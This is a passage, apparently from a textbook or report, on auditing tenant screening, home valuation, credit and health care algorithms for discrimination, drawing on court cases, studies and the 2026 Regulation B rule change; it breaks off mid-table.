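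The two sides disagreed about how informative credit history is. In Greater Boston Legal Services' *Rental Applicants Using Housing Vouchers Settle Ground-Breaking Discrimination Class Action Against SafeRent* (2024), a lawyer for the plaintiffs said there was no evidence that credit scores predict tenants' ability to pay rent. Yet the plaintiffs accepted in their complaint that applicants with higher SafeRent scores generally did better as tenants than those with lower ones. Both claims could be true, because SafeRent also used eviction history. Neither claim shows how well the SafeRent score predicted whether voucher holders would pay their rent.

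#### National credit data and one landlord's applicants

The plaintiffs' evidence of racial disparity came from national credit data for October 2021.

| | Black consumers | Hispanic consumers | White consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median credit score | 612 | 661 | 725 |
| Share with a subprime score | 45.1% | 31.5% | 18.3% |

If a landlord refused everyone with a subprime score and its applicants resembled these consumers, the impact ratio would be 0.67 for Black applicants (54.9/81.7) and 0.84 for Hispanic applicants.

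Metropolitan objected that the complaint contained nothing about "the actual people who applied to rent" at its properties. This objection is serious for an audit because applicants to one building, who are looking for homes at similar rents, may have more similar finances than the general public. The racial claim also concerned only Black and Hispanic voucher holders. All voucher holders have low incomes, so the racial gap in credit scores among them could differ from the national gap.

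Kelley let the claim continue anyway. She reasoned that a policy based on credit will predictably harm groups with worse credit, and she would not penalise the plaintiffs for lacking data that SafeRent kept secret. That is reasonable for deciding whether a lawsuit may proceed, but an auditor with access to the landlord's log should measure the gap directly.

#### What the court decided

SafeRent argued that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to it because landlords make the decisions. Kelley disagreed, reasoning that the Act prohibits making a home unavailable because of race and does not limit liability to whoever makes the final decision. According to the complaint, Metropolitan had told Louis that it did not accept appeals and could not override the screening result. Kelley let the claims under the Fair Housing Act and the state's discrimination law proceed, but dismissed those under the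 state's consumer protection law.

When ruling on a motion to dismiss, a judge has to assume that the facts in a complaint are true. The case then settled without a trial, and SafeRent denied any wrongdoing. The 2023 ruling established that tenants could bring a disparate impact claim against a screening company, but no court found that SafeRent's score had a disparate impact. The complaint did not give acceptance rates for SafeRent's own applicants.

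A log of final decisions can also hide what the score recommended. Douglas and Louis received the same recommendation, but the log would count Douglas as a success because the landlord eventually accepted her after she appealed with help from a housing group. Louis offered references from landlords and employers but got no appeal, and she moved to a home that cost $200 a month more in an area with more crime.

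Other voucher holders may be missing from the log because they never applied. The third plaintiff, a community agency in Somerville, said it could not regularly encourage clients to apply to landlords that used SafeRent, because it lacked the resources to support applications likely to fail. It added that the largest property managers were the most likely to use SafeRent or a similar vendor. If voucher holders were deterred from applying, an audit of people with scores would undercount those the system affected.

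#### The settlement

Kelley approved a $2.275 million settlement on November 20, 2024. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) also places five-year restrictions on what SafeRent may send landlords. The restrictions start within a year after the parties signed.

| Product | Restriction |
|---|---|
| "Affordable" score model | SafeRent sends the underlying records without a score or a recommendation based on one. |
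| "Market" and "no-credit" models | SafeRent sends a score only if the landlord certifies that the applicant is not using a voucher. |
| New SafeRent score | SafeRent may use it for these applications only after the National Fair Housing Alliance, or a similar body acceptable to both sides, finds it "valid when used for voucher-holders". |
| Credit score from another company | SafeRent may still send it if it names the source. |

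The validation clause is a rare legal requirement to test a system on the people it will serve. A vendor could not meet it with results from tenants in general. But the agreement's definitions do not say what "valid" means. In the invented example above, the score would pass a test of whether it ranks voucher holders correctly but fail a test of calibration. The validator should require both tests, and should check whether the recommended cut-off implies the same risk for voucher holders as for other tenants.

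The last row of the table still allows a landlord to refuse a voucher holder because of a conventional credit score, even though the plaintiffs objected above all to the use of credit history. An auditor who tested only SafeRent's own score would miss those refusals.

The agreement also suggests that SafeRent did not know which applicants had vouchers. The file SafeRent had to supply to help find class members contained names and contact details but not voucher status, so claimants had to send proof or let an administrator ask the housing authorities. SafeRent still has no general duty to investigate who has a voucher. A landlord that wants to audit its treatment of voucher holders should record voucher status itself.

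### Weak records and divided responsibility

An earlier case against the same company, under its former name CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, shows how a minor record can keep someone out of a home. The facts come from *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, 2026).

In April 2016 Carmen Arroyo applied to move to a larger home in her building so that her son Mikhail, who had suffered a severe brain injury, could live with her. CoreLogic's CrimSAFE product found a criminal record, and the property manager, WinnResidential, refused him. Arroyo learned in December that the record was a pending shoplifting charge, and in April 2017 that the charge had been withdrawn. WinnResidential let Mikhail move in that June, 14 months after refusing him.

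CrimSAFE let landlords choose which types of offence to search for and how far back to look, up to 99 years for convictions and seven years for charges, including those that had not led to a conviction. WinnResidential kept the details from its on-site manager, who learned only whether CrimSAFE had found a disqualifying record. WinnResidential later said it did not know the facts behind such findings because it had "trust" in CoreLogic's reports.

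In February 2026 the appeals court held that the Fair Housing Act does not exclude screening companies. But it rejected the claim that CoreLogic's product had a disparate impact on Hispanic applicants, because the landlord had set the criteria and made the decision. SafeRent, by contrast, designed a formula that landlords could not change, according to the Massachusetts complaint. The appeals court's decision binds federal courts in Connecticut, New York and Vermont, but not in Massachusetts.

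An auditor should record who chose each setting, because the landlord can shorten a look-back period that causes the gap, but only the vendor can change the weights in a score. The auditor can rerun past applications with a shorter look-back period, or without charges that never led to a conviction, to see whether the gap shrinks. These tests can also help show whether a less discriminatory alternative exists.

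The case also involved a problem that comparing selection rates could not detect. When Arroyo asked CoreLogic for her son's file, the company first demanded a power of attorney, which he lacked the capacity to sign. It later agreed to accept her certificate of conservatorship, a court order that let her act for him, if the copy showed a visible seal. She never supplied such a copy, so the appeals court overturned a ruling against CoreLogic on this point. The company had never before received a request on behalf of someone under a conservatorship. To find barriers this rare, an auditor should try to request and correct a file as a representative of a disabled applicant would.

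### Automated home valuation

An automated valuation model (AVM) estimates a home's price from its characteristics, local sales and price trends. Property websites show these estimates to buyers and sellers, and mortgage lenders may use them in place of an appraiser's. An AVM can be less accurate in some neighbourhoods than in others even if race is not an input.

*Racial Disparities in Automated Valuation Models* (Zhu, Neal and Young, 2024), funded by the Urban Institute, compared automated estimates with sale prices in the Atlanta and Memphis areas. Its main analysis covered about 62,600 sales of single-family homes in 2018. The average error was 36.3% of the sale price in majority-Black neighbourhoods and 13.8% in majority-white ones. A gap of 3.5 percentage points remained after controls for home value, neighbourhood characteristics and home condition.

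#### Three measures, three answers

An auditor can measure valuation error in at least three ways:

signed error = average of (estimate − sale price)

dollar error = average of |estimate − sale price|

percentage error = average of |estimate − sale price| / sale price

Suppose two homes sell in each of two neighbourhoods, at invented prices close to the study's averages for majority-Black and majority-white areas.

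| | Neighbourhood 1 | Neighbourhood 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sale price of each home | $130,000 | $330,000 |
| Estimates | $104,000 and $156,000 | $297,000 and $363,000 |
| Signed error | $0 | $0 |
| Dollar error | $26,000 | $33,000 |
| Percentage error | 20% | 10% |

The model looks equally good in both neighbourhoods by signed error, but worse in neighbourhood 2 by dollar error, and worse in neighbourhood 1 by percentage error.

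Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern in the real data. Signed errors did not differ consistently between majority-Black and majority-white neighbourhoods. Dollar errors were usually smaller in majority-Black neighbourhoods, while percentage errors were about twice as large. An auditor who looked only at signed errors could have reported that the model had no racial bias.

Signed error shows whether a model systematically undervalues homes in Black neighbourhoods, and the model in this study did not. But signed error lets overvaluations offset undervaluations, which doesn't help an owner whose home is undervalued. Percentage error is more relevant to borrowing, because lenders usually limit a loan to a share of the home's value. However, it combines undervaluations, which can block a sale or refinancing, with overvaluations, which can lead a buyer to borrow too much. An auditor should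 also report the separate shares of homes that the model undervalues and overvalues by more than a fixed amount, such as 10%.

#### What the controls remove

Zhu and colleagues then used regression to compare neighbourhoods that were similar in other ways. Each row of the table adds controls to those above it.

| Controls | Extra percentage error in majority-Black neighbourhoods |
|---|---|
| County | 21.0 points |
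| Home value | 4.8 points |
| Variation in the ages and values of nearby homes | 4.0 points |
| Gentrification, distressed sales, income, number of households and turnover | 3.6 points |
| Exterior condition of the home, from aerial images | 3.5 points |

Home value accounts for most of the reduction, partly because the sale price is the denominator of the percentage error. A home that happens to sell for a low price will have a low recorded value and, often, a large percentage error.

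The 21-point and 3.5-point gaps are both useful. The first is the difference in accuracy that residents experience. The second is what remains after comparing similar homes in similar areas, so it helps locate the cause. If past discrimination lowered prices in Black neighbourhoods, controlling for price removes part of that discrimination's effect from the gap. A vendor that reports only the controlled gap may therefore understate the harm, even if it is right about the cause.

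Differences that Zhu and colleagues did not measure, such as recent renovations inside a home, could explain some of the remaining gap, so the gap does not show that race itself affects the AVM. They also trained a machine-learning model to predict the size of the valuation errors. When they changed the neighbourhoods in its data from majority-Black to majority-white, the predicted error fell from 36.2% to 31.2%. They suggest that historic racism could be a key factor. That is plausible, but the experiment changed a label in their own model, not in the AVM.

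#### The sale price as a proxy label

All these measures treat the sale price as the correct value. If discrimination lowers what buyers pay in a Black neighbourhood, a model that predicts those prices perfectly will have no error by these measures, but its estimates will still be too low. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and propose that future research look for a measure of a home's fundamental value. Until one exists, the sale price is a proxy label, and a clean audit shows only that the model reproduces the market equally well in each type of neighbourhood.

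An audit that compares estimates from automated valuation models (AVMs) with sale prices covers only homes that sold, but lenders also use AVMs to value homes whose owners are refinancing. The auditor should check whether the two groups differ in age, condition and price. The auditor should also use estimates made before each home went on the market, because later ones may already include the asking price.

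Zhu and colleagues studied two metropolitan areas using data from a provider they do not name, so the gap could differ in another city or with another model. They also grouped homes by the neighbourhood's racial majority, so the study does not show how the model treats Black owners in mostly white areas.

A lender deciding whether to use an automated valuation model (AVM) should compare it with the appraisers it would replace. Zhu and colleagues cite research suggesting that AVMs may be more accurate than appraisers for refinancing, and a Freddie Mac study in which homes in majority-Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods were more likely to receive a low appraisal. A model with a racial gap could therefore still be fairer than human appraisal.

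#### The federal quality-control rule

Six federal agencies proposed quality-control standards for automated valuation models in mortgage lending in 2023 and adopted them in 2024. The rule requires lenders to have policies for ensuring confidence in the estimates, preventing data manipulation, avoiding conflicts of interest, testing random samples and complying with nondiscrimination law. It does not prescribe an error measure or a maximum gap in error between neighbourhoods. Two lenders could therefore test the same model, choose different measures and reach opposite conclusions. A lender should choose its measures before seeing the results and publish the results for each one.

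### An audit specification for housing

The table sets out a minimum audit for each type of system.

| | Tenant screening | Home valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One score version and cut-off; final decisions by building or region, depending on who can override the score | One model version in one metropolitan area, with results by neighbourhood and price band |
| Groups | Race, sex, disability, families with children and voucher holders, plus race among voucher holders | Neighbourhoods by racial majority, and owners by race where known |
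| Main measures | Selection rates before and after overrides and appeals; missed rent by score band; time to a decision | Signed, dollar and percentage error; shares of homes undervalued and overvalued by more than 10% |
| Data | All scores, reasons for refusal, voucher status, appeals and rent payments | Estimates from before listing, sale prices and the condition of each home |
| Record check | A random sample of refusals, compared with the original court and credit files | A random sample of large errors, compared with property records |
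| Alternatives to test | Counting the voucher, dropping debts unrelated to renting, shortening look-back periods | Adding data on condition, or using an appraiser where the model is unreliable |

The landlord company from the earlier examples has 1,500 applicants with vouchers and 8,500 without, enough to detect a gap as small as about 4 percentage points in the score's recommendations. If only 60 of the voucher holders belong to the smaller racial group, the company can reliably detect a gap between them and other voucher holders only if it is at least about 18 points. The company should report that comparison as unresolved unless the gap is very large, and ask the vendor for results from similar landlords.

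The company's score leaves out vouchers, so the most useful test is to score the 1,500 applications again using only the tenant's share of the rent. This requires the vendor's cooperation but no data on race. Auditors can then use payment records to check whether voucher holders miss rent less often than other tenants with the same score. The records cover only people the company accepted, a limitation that matters even more in lending.

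Disability needs a different approach because many applicants may not disclose it. The company should log each request for an exception or other accommodation, the decision, and how many days it took. The paired test applications described earlier can show whether scores differ when income comes from disability benefits rather than wages.

The record check catches errors that affect every group equally and so leave the impact ratio unchanged. If the company refuses 4,000 people a year and 5% of the refusals rest on a wrong or outdated record, these errors affect 200 people a year. If the auditor checked a random sample of 200 refusals and found 10 such errors, the 95% interval for the error rate would run from about 2% to 8%. The auditor should report each error to the vendor and confirm that the vendor has corrected its database, since the record could otherwise lead another landlord to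 refuse the same person.

Several mistakes can make a failing system appear to pass:

- **Counting a successful appeal as an ordinary acceptance.** The log should keep the first recommendation and the date of every later change.
- **Using income as a substitute for voucher status.** Many low-income applicants have no voucher, so the comparison would mix people with very different rent bills.
- **Testing the vendor's score but not the credit score next to it.** Staff may refuse people because of either one.
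- **Averaging valuation errors across a city.** Accurate estimates in areas with many sales can hide poor ones elsewhere.
- **Leaving out homes the model could not value.** If these are concentrated in certain neighbourhoods, the audit will overstate how well the model serves them.

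## Auditing credit systems

A lender can treat people unfairly even when it approves them. It may charge them a higher interest rate or give them a lower credit limit than their risk justifies, and an audit of approvals alone would miss both. A low limit can also hurt a person's credit score later, because scores tend to fall when people use a large share of their available credit. A $500 debt uses half of a $1,000 limit but a tenth of a $5,000 limit.

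Lenders also lack some of the data an auditor needs. They see repayment records only for the applicants they approve, and they know little about people with short credit histories ("thin files").

### Repayment records for approved borrowers only

Lenders have no repayment records for the applicants they refuse, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. The earlier lender's system accepted 44 of 100 applicants from group B, and 32 of those 44 would repay. An auditor can eventually count those 32, but the false negative rate also depends on how many of the 56 refused applicants would have repaid, which nobody knows.

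| Refused applicants who would have repaid | False negative rate for group B |
|---|---|
| 0 of 56 | 0% |
| 8 of 56 | 20% |
| 28 of 56 | 47% |
| 56 of 56 | 64% |

The lender's loan records would look the same in all four cases, so an auditor could not tell from them whether the system refuses none of the group's good borrowers or nearly two-thirds of them. Positive predictive value (32/44, or 73%) is the only error measure that needs no data on refused applicants.

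Auditors can narrow this range in several ways, each of which relies on an assumption. Reject inference uses the repayments of approved applicants to predict whether refused applicants with similar records would have repaid. It assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics repay at the same rate whether or not the lender approved them. Suppose loan officers consider 100 applicants with similar scores and approve 40 after seeing savings that nobody enters in the system. If 36 of the 40 repay (90%), reject inference predicts that 54 of the 60 refused applicants would have repaid. If only 42 of the 60 would have (70%), the method makes the lender look too strict. A fully automated lender avoids this error, but it approves nobody below its cut-off, so the method has to extrapolate from people with better scores.

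Randomised approvals give more reliable evidence. The lender approves a few people at random from those it would normally refuse, and sees who repays. If it approves 100 people just below the cut-off and 70 repay, the 95% interval for the repayment rate in that band is about 61% to 79%. If only 25 of the 100 belong to group B, the interval for group B is about 18 points either way. The lender cannot narrow that interval by approving group B applicants at a higher rate, because it would then be using race to decide who gets a loan. It would have to run the experiment for longer. The experiment also harms the 30 people who default, so the lender should keep the loans small and stay close to the cut-off.

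Credit bureau data can show whether refused applicants borrowed elsewhere and repaid. The auditor has to assume that applicants who borrowed elsewhere resemble those who found no other loan. They may well be safer, since another lender accepted them, but they may also have paid a higher interest rate, which would make default more likely.

A lender should first report the full range of possible false negative rates, then the narrower estimate and the method used to produce it. If two methods give very different results, the narrower estimate is of little use.

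### Less accurate scores for thin files

A credit score can be correct on average for a group and still distinguish poorly between its members. Suppose one group has long credit files and another has thin ones. In each group, half the people have a 96% chance of repaying and the other half have a 64% chance. Suppose also that a score sorts people into a high and a low band, and puts 95% of those with long files in the right band but only 70% of those with thin files.

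| | Long files | Thin files |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment rate in the high band | 94% | 86% |
| Repayment rate in the low band | 66% | 74% |
| Approved by a lender that requires 90% | Half | Nobody |
| Approved by a lender that requires 70% | Half | Everyone |

The two groups are equally creditworthy, and a lender that uses these repayment rates as its predictions is perfectly calibrated for both. But a strict lender refuses everyone with a thin file, while a lenient one approves them all, including the half with a 64% chance of repaying. A vendor that tests its score only at a lenient cut-off would therefore miss the harm the score causes at a strict one.

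*How Costly is Noise?* (2021) estimated that credit scores in the US mortgage market were substantially less precise for low-income and minority applicants. These applicants also had a higher average risk of default, and their risks varied less from person to person. The paper used a model of lenders who screen applicants with a noisy credit score and other signals, and fitted it to mortgage data separately by income and minority status.

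The precision figures depend on the model's assumptions about how lenders decide. The effect on applicants depends on what else a lender knows, since good information on income or savings can make up for a noisy score. An auditor should compare how well the score ranks people within the long-file group and within the short-file group. A weaker ranking in one group doesn't prove that the score is noisier there, because people with similar risks are harder to rank with any score.

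Changing the cut-off cannot supply missing information about applicants with little credit history, so the lender could instead test whether rent payments or bank records that applicants agree to share improve predictions for this group.

### Prices and profits

A higher average interest rate for one group is weak evidence of unfair pricing, because lenders charge riskier borrowers more. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compared profits instead, an approach from the economist Gary Becker. If a lender prices risk accurately, its loans to each group should be about equally profitable. For example, if it charges 15% on one-year loans and expects 5% of borrowers to repay nothing, its expected return is 0.95 × 1.15 − 1, or 9.25%. If only 3% of women default, it earns 11.55% on their loans, which suggests that it overcharges them.

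Coots and colleagues studied a large US online platform that approves and prices personal loans without human involvement. They calculated the annual return on 79,251 three-year loans from 2019.

| Borrowers | Annual return |
|---|---|
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Black | 7.7% |
| Men | 8.3% |
| Women | 9.1% |

The platform seems to have given relatively favourable prices to Black borrowers and to men. Lower risk doesn't explain the lower returns on their loans. The platform deliberately seeks higher returns on riskier loans, and these borrowers were among the riskiest groups, with some of the platform's highest target returns.

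Coots and colleagues trace the gaps partly to miscalibration. A model they trained on the platform's inputs overestimated risk for women and underestimated it for Black borrowers. This evidence is indirect because the platform withheld its own risk score. Adding race and gender as inputs would correct the error, but the researchers say it would violate US fair lending law.

Comparing default rates would not have been a good substitute. Suppose a lender estimates every risk perfectly and approves anyone below 10%. If the approved borrowers in group A have risks of 2% and 4%, and those in group B have risks of 6% and 8%, the groups' default rates are 3% and 7%. The rates differ even though the lender applied the same standard to both groups, a problem economists call inframarginality.

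The profit test covers only people who received a loan. A lender could earn equal returns from two groups while wrongly refusing many more people in one of them. The study also covers a single platform and relies on BISG estimates of race.

An auditor should ask which part of a loan's price reflects the borrower's credit risk. According to Coots and colleagues, creditworthiness is the only business objective that US courts have accepted as a justification for disparities in lending. A lender that charges more to people who are unlikely to shop around would struggle to justify the resulting disparity by creditworthiness.

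### Where the applicants come from

A lender shapes its pool of applicants through its branches, advertising and mailing lists. Suppose it mails offers only to people with credit scores above 680, and that half of group A and a quarter of group B in its market have such scores.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in the market | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Received an offer | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Applied | 500 | 250 |
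| Approved | 400 | 200 |

The system approves 80% of applicants from each group, an impact ratio of 1.00, yet adults in group B are half as likely to get a loan because they are half as likely to apply. If the lender later accepts applications from anyone through its website, the impact ratio could drop sharply with no change to the system. A new marketing campaign can also change who applies, so it is a good reason to repeat an audit.

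Mortgage lenders can compare their applicants with an unusually good benchmark, the data on individual applications and loans that the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 requires lenders to report and publish. If Black people make up 20% of mortgage applicants in a county but 8% of one lender's applicants there, that lender should examine its branches and advertising before it adjusts its model. Auditors cannot tell from the public data whether a refusal was justified, because the data leave out credit scores and later repayments.

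A national test can also miss a local gap, as the earlier example of two income bands showed. In mortgage lending, the type of home can have the same effect as income. A system that approves fewer loans for factory-built homes could pass a national test but fail one in a county where far more Native American than white applicants want to buy such homes.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

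If an audit finds a gap, the lender can look for another model that predicts repayment about as well with a smaller gap. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how US lenders test their models. The interviews suggest this general sequence:

1. Rate each model by its effect on consumers. Approval and pricing models get the most testing.
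2. Review the inputs and remove protected characteristics and close proxies for them.
3. Measure the gaps between groups, using impact ratios or standardised mean differences (the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation).
4. If a gap is large and statistically significant, build alternative models.
5. Compare their accuracy and gaps with those of the original.
6. Let the business side decide whether to adopt an alternative, and document the search.

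Lenders varied greatly in how hard they searched for a fairer model. Most removed one input at a time and retrained the model. A few built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest whose performance was within 1% or 2% of the original's. Removing one input at a time can easily miss a better model. With 20 inputs, it tries only 20 alternatives, although there are more than a million possible combinations. If two inputs contain much the same information, removing either one changes little, because the other remains.

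#### How much accuracy to give up

No regulator has specified how well a less discriminatory alternative model must perform. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) describes three thresholds that lenders use. The alternative may have to perform within one or two percentage points of the current model, fall within the confidence interval of the current model's performance, or outperform an earlier version of the lender's system.

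Lenders often measure a model's performance by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen repayer above a randomly chosen defaulter. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. One person told Black and colleagues that modellers would object to a change of 0.000001. Another pointed out that lenders may let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it, and asked why they would not accept the same loss to reduce a disparity. This argument is strong because a lender that tolerates such a decline in routine use can hardly claim that avoiding it is a business necessity when the aim is to reduce a disparity.

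*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) suggests that the cost can be low. It compares models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, with a default rate of 15.2% within a year. The impact ratios are for a marginalised ethnic and socioeconomic group.

| Model | AUC | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, a simple standard model | 0.734 | 0.67 |
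| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| With reweighing | 1.1 points lower than without it | 0.85 |
| With adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

Reweighing gives some training records more influence, so that group membership and repayment are unrelated in the weighted data. Adversarial debiasing trains one model to predict repayment and a second to predict each person's group from the first model's output. It penalises the first model when the second predicts correctly.

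A loss of 1.1 points means the model puts about 11 more pairs in every 1,000 in the wrong order. The change in accuracy from adopting a fairer model also depends on which model the lender already uses. Replacing the logistic regression with the adversarially debiased model would improve both accuracy and the impact ratio, while replacing the neural network with it would lower AUC by 2.7 points.

These results come from one lender. Default rates cover only people who received loans, so the models may perform differently on refused applicants. AUC also averages over every possible cut-off, but a lender uses only one, so it should compare defaults at its planned approval rate. If it makes 6,000 loans and the default rate rises from 8.0% to 8.3%, it has 18 more defaults to weigh against the smaller gap.

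#### Obstacles inside lenders

Both of Alcarva's methods use group membership during training, though the finished model doesn't need it. Many US lenders avoid such methods because they fear any use of race in building a model counts as intentional discrimination. Black and colleagues found that lenders often withhold group data from the team that builds the model and leave testing to a separate team. One engineer said modellers would be told to change a model without seeing the analysis, so they didn't know what to fix. One lender gives its modellers an automatic bias estimator but limits how often they can run it, so they can't work out applicants' race by trial and error.

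After a search through thousands of models, the chosen model also needs a final test on new records, because its measured gap may be the smallest partly by chance. If 1,000 equally fair candidates each had an independent measurement error of 2 percentage points, the best would look about 6 points better than it was. Candidates tested on the same applicants have related errors, so the real effect is smaller, but measuring it requires new records. Those records should come from the lender's own market, since a model that narrows the gap on a national file may not narrow it among local applicants.

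### Testing language models

Some lenders may want a language model to summarise applications, assess a borrower's explanation of missed payments or recommend a decision. The model could read names, addresses and free text that conventional credit scores don't use, and its recommendations could depend on what these details suggest about the borrower's race.

An auditor can test a credit model for racial bias with pairs of applications that differ only in the name. Suppose a model assesses 500 applications twice, once with a name common among white Americans and once with a name common among Black Americans. It recommends 30 applications only under the white name and 12 only under the Black name. The net gap is 3.6 percentage points, and chance alone would produce an imbalance that large less than 1% of the time.

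The auditor should also submit the same application twice, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. The test should use the lender's actual instructions, documents and model version. Passing the test would show only that the applicant's name made no detectable difference. The model could still have a disparate impact through income or credit history, which the paired applications hold constant.

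### The change to Regulation B

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in credit on grounds that include race, sex, age and income from public assistance. For decades Regulation B, which implements the Act, recognised an "effects test" for disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test in a rule published on April 22, 2026 and in force since July 21. Regulation B now states that the Act does not provide for the effects test.

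The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) bases the change mainly on the wording of the statute. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims under laws that refer to the effects of an action, such as the Fair Housing Act, which bans making a home unavailable because of race. The credit statute has no similar phrase. In a 1976 report, a Senate committee invited courts to look at the effects of a lender's practices, but the Bureau gives the report little weight without support in the statute's text. The Bureau also shares the concern behind Executive Order 14281 that race-conscious decisions raise constitutional problems.

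Opponents have a good reply to the textual argument, because in *Inclusive Communities* the Supreme Court also allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act's section on property loans, which has no wording about effects. The Bureau answers that the same section has an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless if the section banned only intentional discrimination. Opponents point to a similar clue in the credit statute, which bases punitive damages partly on how far a violation was intentional. The Bureau reads that as referring to degrees of intent.

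The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have found that it does, although the Supreme Court vacated one of those judgments on other grounds. Two more have assumed that it does without deciding the question. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) predicts that the issue will reach the Supreme Court and that the Court's conservative majority may well side with the Bureau.

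#### The lawsuits

The National Fair Housing Alliance, another nonprofit and two fair lending consultancies sued the Bureau in Washington, D.C., on May 27, 2026. They argue that it exceeded its authority and broke the rules for making regulations. They also challenge the appointment of its acting director, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026). They did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect with the case still pending. The last scheduled brief is due on January 12, 2027.

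The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed a second lawsuit in federal district court in Boston on October 29, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Both lawsuits also challenge the narrower ban on discouraging applicants. This ban no longer covers decisions about where to open branches or advertise, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

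#### What still applies

Lenders may not use a neutral criterion as a deliberate proxy for race. Mortgage lenders also remain subject to disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. For credit cards, car loans and other loans unrelated to housing, borrowers can still sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and argue that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has misread it, since courts need not defer to the Bureau's reading.

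State law matters more as a result. Greenberg Traurig names New York and Illinois among the states whose laws allow disparate impact claims in credit. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders of this on the day the Bureau published its rule. New Jersey has adopted its own disparate impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

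The change may reduce testing by more than it reduces legal risk. In interviews Black and colleagues conducted before the final rule, lenders' staff said routine examinations by regulators motivated them far more than lawsuits did. One lawyer said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". A lender that stops testing would also lose the evidence it needs to defend against a claim in New York or a mortgage case.

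### What lenders may collect about race

Mortgage lenders have to ask applicants about race, ethnicity and sex, though applicants can decline to answer. For most other consumer loans, Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking about race. A lender may ask in order to test its own compliance if it explains the purpose and makes clear that applicants need not answer. Most lenders instead use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates race and ethnicity from surname and address.

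Several lenders and trade groups asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep using such estimates. The CFPB declined to add guidance, saying the details would be too complex for a regulation. That decision doesn't prohibit the estimates, and lenders still need them to check their compliance with state law. A lender should record why it makes the estimates and keep them out of individual decisions.

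An engineer told Black and colleagues that lenders tested mainly for race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that. Missing data is a poor excuse for ignoring other groups that the credit statute protects, since lenders usually know an applicant's age and often know whether the applicant's income comes from public assistance.

### An audit specification for credit

The audit should cover one loan product, one model version and one market area at a time. A lender that buys a credit score should test the score as part of its own system, because fair lending examinations do not cover the score's vendor.

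| Possible harm | Main measures | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | Impact ratio; range for the false negative rate | All applications; random approvals just below the cut-off |
| Overpricing | Interest rate at equal predicted risk; return on loans | All offers, including those applicants turned down; repayments |
| Low credit limits | Limit at equal income and predicted risk | Limits at opening and a year later |
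| Poor scores for thin files | Calibration and AUC by length of credit history | Scores; number and age of accounts |
| Missing applicants | Each group's share of offers, inquiries and applications | Mailing lists, branch areas and, for mortgages, public disclosure data |
| An avoidable gap | Best alternative within a tolerance fixed in advance | Training records; new local records for the final test |

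An auditor can test approvals, prices and credit limits as soon as the lender makes its offers, but the full return on a three-year loan takes three years to measure. By then, the lender may have replaced the model. The auditor can use payments more than 60 days late in the first year as an early warning, then check whether they predict final losses equally well in each group.

Suppose an online lender has 20,000 applicants a year, including 2,000 from a smaller group, and approves about 55%. If it knows every applicant's group, it can reliably detect a gap in approval rates of about 3 percentage points. If interest rates among approved borrowers have a standard deviation of 5 points, it can also detect a difference in average rates of about half a point. In a state with 1,000 applicants, 100 of them from the smaller group, the smallest approval gap it could reliably detect is about 15 points.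 All these comparisons would be less precise if the lender had to estimate group membership with BISG. If the model and cut-off have not changed, the lender should combine several years of a state's applications. It should report state-level gaps that are too small to detect reliably as unresolved.

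## Auditing health care systems

The usual harm from a health care AI system is a missed need or a wrong diagnosis, and the patient may never find out about it. Patients get no refusal letter when a model ranks them too low for a nurse to call, marks their scan as normal, or fails to raise an alert, so they are unlikely to complain.

Health care AI systems score many patients who never applied for anything. An insurer may score everyone it covers and offer extra help to people with the top few percent of scores, so the population served can include people who have not seen a doctor for years.

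Equal selection rates are often the wrong goal in medicine. Breast cancer is far more common in women than in men, and sickle cell disease is more common in Black Americans than in white Americans, so a system that flagged equal shares of each group for these diseases would work badly. But a hospital can't assume that every difference in its records reflects a real difference in health. A group with fewer recorded cases of a disease may have the disease less often, or doctors may have tested its members less.

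Hospitals also differ in disease rates, which change how often a model's flags are correct, and in equipment and routines. One emergency department may order a blood test for every patient with chest pain, while another orders it only when a doctor is worried. A model that treats a missing test as a sign of good health will perform differently in the two departments.

### Spending as a proxy for need

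A proxy label is a recorded quantity that a developer uses in place of the one that matters. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found the best-known example in a commercial model that chose patients for "high-risk care management", a programme of dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The model used a year of insurance claims, including age and sex but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs over the next year. The health system treated this prediction as a measure of need. It automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

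Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They compared the scores with how ill the patients were and how much their care later cost.

| | Black patients | White patients |
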